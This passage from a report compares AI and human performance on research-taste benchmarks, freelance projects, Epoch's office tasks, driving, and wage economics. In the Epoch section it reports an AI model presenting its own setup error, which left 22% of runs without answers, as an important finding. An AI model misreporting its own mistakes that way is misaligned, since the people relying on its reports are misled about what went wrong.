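Even the 60% score could be luck, because if 19 models guessed at random on each of the 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, so it probably did a little better than chance.

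Newer models have not improved on this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance while two other new models scored near chance. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 that month, so a model can be very good at working out the rules of a game without sharing these researchers' preferences.

A score below chance may be bad luck, but it can also come from a consistent preference for things the researchers disliked. Baig and colleagues had found one such preference in the earlier models. Their instructions told both the researchers and the models to judge a proposal on its merits, not on how directly it answered the question, but the models often judged it on directness anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 agreed with only 31% of the labels, compared with 69% when the questions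 were different. Hiding the question raised the average score of five models by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

When five leading models were asked which of two proposals was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 or more, but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences. The models might have scored better by picking whichever proposal they considered more novel.

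### What the labels measure

The 77% estimate for humans comes from the cases on which these researchers agreed most, so it does not mean that researchers judge 77% of ordinary proposals correctly. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgements in which a researcher had reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which was reasonable because a test needs reliable labels.

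The labels also depend heavily on a few people, since three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 and one of those three supplied 38. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared each label with the scores of two of the labeller's coworkers who had not taken part in the labeller's discussion. When the two proposals answered different questions, their scores often came from different people, one of whom might mark more harshly, which probably lowers the estimate a little.

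Some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Removing the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs. On these, the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5's score rises to 62%, narrowing the gap from 17 percentage points to 8.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. A team member accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might improve the judgements of both people and models.

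The discussions did more than make people give in to each other. An analysis of 129 disagreements attributed 17% to someone misreading a proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. Another 23% came from different predictions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of what makes a project valuable. A conversation can bring people's predictions and values closer together without making them right.

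Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with a group and can't show who judged well. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, enough time to see only a few projects finished. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, their shared preferences could reflect real knowledge or just what people in their field currently like. Their strong confidence doesn't show which, because the typhoid doctor was confident too. Experts can also be wrong as a group. In a study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-written research ideas much lower once someone had tried them.

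A model that agreed with experts would still be useful, since it could give a researcher the feedback a colleague would. But the gap between 60% and 77% is weak evidence that people are better at picking research that will succeed.

### Tests against results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether experts and language models could tell which of two competing methods from published papers had performed better in experiments. On questions about language research, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Ordinary language models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better. But when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers, it got 64.4% of the experts' questions right, and 77% of a larger set.

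The recognition account predicts this result. Only one model had practised on thousands of such pairs with feedback, and it learned something that the experts and the ordinary models hadn't. But predicting which of two methods will score higher is a small part of judging research, and papers mostly report methods that worked.

*TastyBench* distinguishes between choosing which research problem to pursue and choosing how to pursue it. AI has made more progress on the second. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight unpublished AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. At least two human experts also attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

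Sherburn measured how much compute for experiments a model needed to match the human standard. A model that reached the same score with half the compute would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The model was probably better than the experts at choosing experiments, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the test had only eight problems.

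By this measure, the leading models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of recent acceleration. The models have apparently improved much more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, describes a test in which Claude read the record of a research project up to the point where the researchers took a detour, then proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the project had turned out, compared the proposal with what the researchers did next. It preferred Opus 4.7's proposals in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the test used cases where the researchers had taken a detour, and an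 AI judge may favour AI proposals.

The evidence on choosing a whole project is less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions about as well as the researchers did, but were far behind on specific approaches. The test rewards agreement with what researchers chose to do, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against a model. *TastyBench* used a different measure, how quickly papers collect citations, which depends on fashion as well as quality.

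Developers can train models to choose experiments because a computer can run the experiments and report the results within hours. It isn't clear whether this training will also make models better at choosing projects whose value takes years to emerge. In the LessWrong discussion, the member of the TASTE team suspected that skill at one hard-to-check task doesn't carry over easily to others, because otherwise models would already be much stronger. If so, developers will have to use experts' opinions to train models to choose projects with slow results, and the models will learn the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge.

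## Paid work: freelance projects, office tasks and driving

Paid work is usually easier to judge than a choice of research project, because a client or employer either accepts the work or sends it back, while researchers often never learn whether they chose the right project. Tests based on real jobs can use that decision to compare AI with people on complete tasks, including the tedious parts that puzzles and proofs leave out.

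### Grading 240 freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them on the freelance platform Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe one project to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 29 hours and $600, or about $21 an hour.

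An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the work they ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects where a majority accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

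| Date | Best agent so far | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. About 18% of the agents' results contained corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Graders rated 46% as poor quality and 15% as inconsistent, for example because a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

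The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject nearly every project. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked the results that graders had accepted to catch false successes. The researchers expected disagreements to become more common as AI work grew more complex, and disagreements matter more now that the best model succeeds on two projects in five.

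### From six accepted projects to ninety-nine

Part of the rise came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. Fable 5.2, for example, failed to notice that the website it had made for Mollick was dull.

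Better test conditions can't explain most of the rise, though. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the test's developers extended the time limit and added software. In July, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, although it could spend three times as much on each. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reported scores of about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, half of Fable 5.2's score.

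By July the failures were harder to spot. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good only because it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen.

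A grader has to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI judges often don't. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. AI judges also overrated GPT-4's short stories. The Center's judge still ranked the models well, so it could be useful for tracking progress between human gradings.

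Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They can finish in minutes some art or programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a game that runs in real time, tasks a professional can do quickly. The kind of output seems to matter more than how long the work takes a person. Most tasks in GDPval, a test from OpenAI, involve producing documents and spreadsheets. Experts rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's on 71% of GDPval tasks, but the model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

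The index isn't a fair sample of all remote work either. Graders had to be able to inspect every result in a web browser, so it contains a lot of design, video and 3D work. It excludes jobs that depend on other people, such as tutoring and project management. Every project comes with complete instructions, whereas real clients often change their minds or discover what they want only after seeing a draft. Brand and Burnham therefore think very high scores on such tests would change professional jobs without eliminating them. Workers would spend more time planning, delegating to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do.

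### Epoch AI's own office tasks

The research institute Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment by giving models tasks from its own work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

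Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would consider a task ready to automate only if a model met all of them, and it would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

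The models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher who saw this many missing answers would first suspect a mistake in the setup.

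Fable 5.1 had to design a chart after seeing many examples of Epoch's style in its input. Its chart had so much information that it was hard to read, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Learning a house style from examples is a practical test of sample efficiency, and the model missed what the examples had in common.

Work that meets 65% of the requirements can be a long way from acceptable. Suppose a task has k requirements and a model meets each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

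p^k

If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it has a 1.3% chance of completing the task. It would need a 93% chance on each requirement to complete half of such tasks.

The same arithmetic may help explain why scores for whole projects stayed near zero for so long and then rose quickly. If a project has 20 details that a client cares about, raising p from 83% to 96% increases the share of acceptable projects from 2.4% to 44%. Real mistakes aren't independent, though, and by this formula longer projects should usually be harder, but the Center for AI Safety didn't find that. Still, a similar gap appears on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, where the best agent has an overall score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

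Epoch repeated its test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, although the two in its title led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

These results slightly understate what AI can do at Epoch. Before the October test, the researchers removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to look for what AI still can't do, but if testers remove every task that AI masters, people will be ahead on whatever is left, even if it is a shrinking part of the job.

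Running a business involves many such tasks at once. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start one that would earn him at least $20,000 a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before bidding began. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this in a semester. He stopped before the business opened, partly because some of the systems it needed didn't exist yet. He suspects the business would need a few hours of human work a week.

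### Twenty hours of lessons and billions of miles

Driving shows most clearly how differently people and machines learn, because both do the same job on the same roads. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, and 15 billion in simulation. At 20 miles an hour, the simulated miles alone would take 750 million hours.

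All this data has produced a very good driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) gives the company's results for more than 270 million miles with no one at the wheel, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year would need 20,000 years to go that far. Even so, the distance is too short for a firm comparison of deaths, since Americans have only about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles.

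Waymo's driverless cars can still fail in situations that most people would understand immediately. Several drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the cars from freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

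Few learner drivers practise approaching a row of police cars, but they don't need to, because they already know what police do and why someone might close a road. A driving system that lacks this knowledge has to learn from examples, and such closures are rare even in 270 million miles. The Waymo cars also share much the same software, so these mistakes took a whole fleet off the freeways, whereas other drivers in the state can carry on when one person misreads a roadblock. But once engineers find a fix, they can send it to every car, while each new human driver has to learn from the beginning.

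### Is the driving comparison fair?

A teenager starting 20 hours of driving practice has already spent sixteen years, or about 80,000 waking hours, seeing, moving around and watching other people drive. Even counting those years as training data, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much. Waymo's simulations fit his estimate, at more than 9,000 times the teenager's waking hours, but its 270 million driverless miles amount to only about 170 times those hours. Neither ratio is a very reliable measure of training data, because Waymo also uses simulation for testing and already had a working driver before most of those miles.

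A fair comparison of sample efficiency also requires both learners to reach the same level of skill, and these two don't. New drivers are not very good. Americans aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. Waymo has had little reason to find out how much data its system would need to match a new teenage driver, because it would struggle to sell rides at that level of skill.

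Another difference is that the car has to react many times a second, so its model must run on a computer in the car rather than in a distant data centre. If that computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, it can hold at most 16 billion parameters at one byte each. A network with one parameter for each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses would need over 6,000 times as much memory. Small models learn less from each example, so carmakers may be using extra data partly to make up for small computers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a company can train a large model on the data and then use it to teach a smaller one, as Waymo does.

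Byrnes claims that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years of general experience. This avoids most of the objections above, because it gives the algorithm the same advantages as a teenager. The algorithm could spend those years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. He argues that if any algorithm could then learn to drive competently, somebody would have used it, because this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

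The small computer in the car is a reason not to sell such a system, but it doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated one on a test track. The computation needed for training may also be within reach. Training a network of a hundred trillion parameters once on a hundred billion tokens of experience takes 6 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula, 6 × N × D. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. But current methods would learn badly from so little data with so large a network, and hundreds of repeated passes or extensive imagined practice would multiply the computation. Byrnes is therefore probably right that a method is missing, but nobody has run the full experiment, so it is unclear how far the known methods would get.

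Robots allow a cleaner comparison, since a person can operate the same machine by remote control. Patel notes that people learn to control almost any humanoid robot or robot arm this way within hours. AI developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but AI-controlled robots still can't reliably do complicated, open-ended tasks. Since the person and the AI use the same body, the difference has to come from what the person already knows and how quickly they learn.

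### When costly training pays

Companies care more about the total cost of a job than about sample efficiency. Patel points out that AI companies can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even extremely wasteful training can be profitable. A person who tried to read every public program on the internet would still have most of them left to read at retirement age, and even a fully trained person can work on only one project at a time. A model can read them all within months and then work for millions of customers at once.

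The break-even point is easy to calculate. Suppose that teaching a model a skill costs F, that each task then costs c for computing and checking, and that a person would charge w. Automation pays if the number of tasks, n, is large enough that

n × (w − c) > F

If F is $10 million, w is $200 and c is $5, the company needs about 51,000 tasks to break even. That would take months for an accounting job that thousands of firms need every week, but about a century for a job that comes up 500 times a year.

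Human sample efficiency therefore stays valuable when tasks are rare, because n is small, and when tasks change quickly. If new laws or tools make a skill outdated every year, the company has to pay much of F again each time, while a person may catch up in a few days.

When c is higher than w, people are cheaper no matter how often the task comes up. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

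Failed attempts add to the cost as well. Mazeika and colleagues measure how much AI lowers the price of their projects with

1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable price for each project) ÷ (sum of the professionals' prices)

If AI fails at a project, the cheapest acceptable price is the professional's, so the measure leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. In July Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, or $36,000 for all 240. The 38 projects it completed would be worth $22,800 at the average price of $600. With the same limit, Fable 5.2's 99 projects would be worth $59,400, so trying AI on every project might now pay. But the six projects Manus completed in 2025 were worth $287 each. If Fable 5.2's were worth the same, they would total about $28,000, less than the $36,000 limit. The client would also have to work out which results to keep.

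Rare tasks are already losing some of their protection. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of new ARC-AGI-3 games in context, with no training on the individual games. If a model can learn a company's procedures the same way, from a folder of documents, F is close to zero and the task's rarity no longer matters. Epoch gave the models it tested such documents, and the models fell short mostly on tasks that needed judgement. So human workers are safest where a task is rare and the written instructions leave out much of what matters.

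Patel thinks many jobs include such problems every day, even software engineering, which people often expect AI to take over first. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, because AI makes their work more valuable. He says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that works, people will lose this advantage in every occupation at about the same time.

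### Comparative advantage and wages

People could still have work even if AI became better than they are at everything. The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that comparative advantage would keep them employed as long as computing power is limited. Computing time used for bookkeeping can't be used to design drugs. If drug design earns far more, it makes sense to use AI for that and pay people to keep the books, even though AI would do it better.

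How much employers would pay depends on the price of computing. In the earlier example, the person wrote one plan an hour and the AI system wrote ten. If the AI system costs $200 an hour to run, each of its plans costs $20, so no employer who cares only about price will pay the person more than $20 an hour to write plans. For any task, the highest possible wage is

price of an hour of AI × (person's hourly output ÷ AI's hourly output)

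and the person should choose the task for which this is highest.

| Price of an hour of AI | Cost of a plan written by AI | Highest hourly wage for writing plans |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $50 |
| $200 | $20 | $20 |
| $20 | $2 | $2 |

The person has the comparative advantage in plans in every row, even at $2 an hour. Smith's argument works best when computing power is scarce and has very valuable uses, because drug companies and others then bid up its price. If better chips and new data centres push the price down faster than demand pushes it up, the highest possible wage falls too.

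A low wage would buy more if AI also made most goods cheaper, but food and housing need land and energy, and data centres compete for both. Smith acknowledges that AI could make people poorer in this way and suggests that governments could limit its energy use.

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1983 that the role of people in production would shrink just as the role of horses in farming had when tractors arrived. A horse may have kept a comparative advantage in some farm work, but this didn't help if the work was worth less than the horse's feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. People are in a stronger position than horses because they can own shares in the new machines and vote to tax them, although any income they received this way wouldn't be wages.

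In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that automation could raise or lower wages. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation gradually moves up the ranking. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and automation reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than companies build the equipment that the remaining jobs require.

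Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He concludes that some people may keep their jobs, and that their wages will approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what they do, as in the table. That could be a good wage if their work takes a lot of computation. But as computing power grows, wages would shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, and almost all income would go to the owners of the computers.

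Early evidence on employment comes from a 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing, and pay had changed little. Experience may protect older workers because much of what they know isn't written down where a model could be trained on it. If so, fewer beginners' jobs today could mean fewer people with that experience later.

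Human sample efficiency can raise the most a worker could charge for a rare task, because the cost of training an AI to do it is spread over few results. If a company spends $10 million to automate a task that comes up 500 times a year and changes completely after five years, training alone adds $4,000 to each result, however cheap computing becomes. A person who can learn the task in a week could charge nearly that much per result. But most other people could learn it quickly too, and workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere would offer to do it for less.
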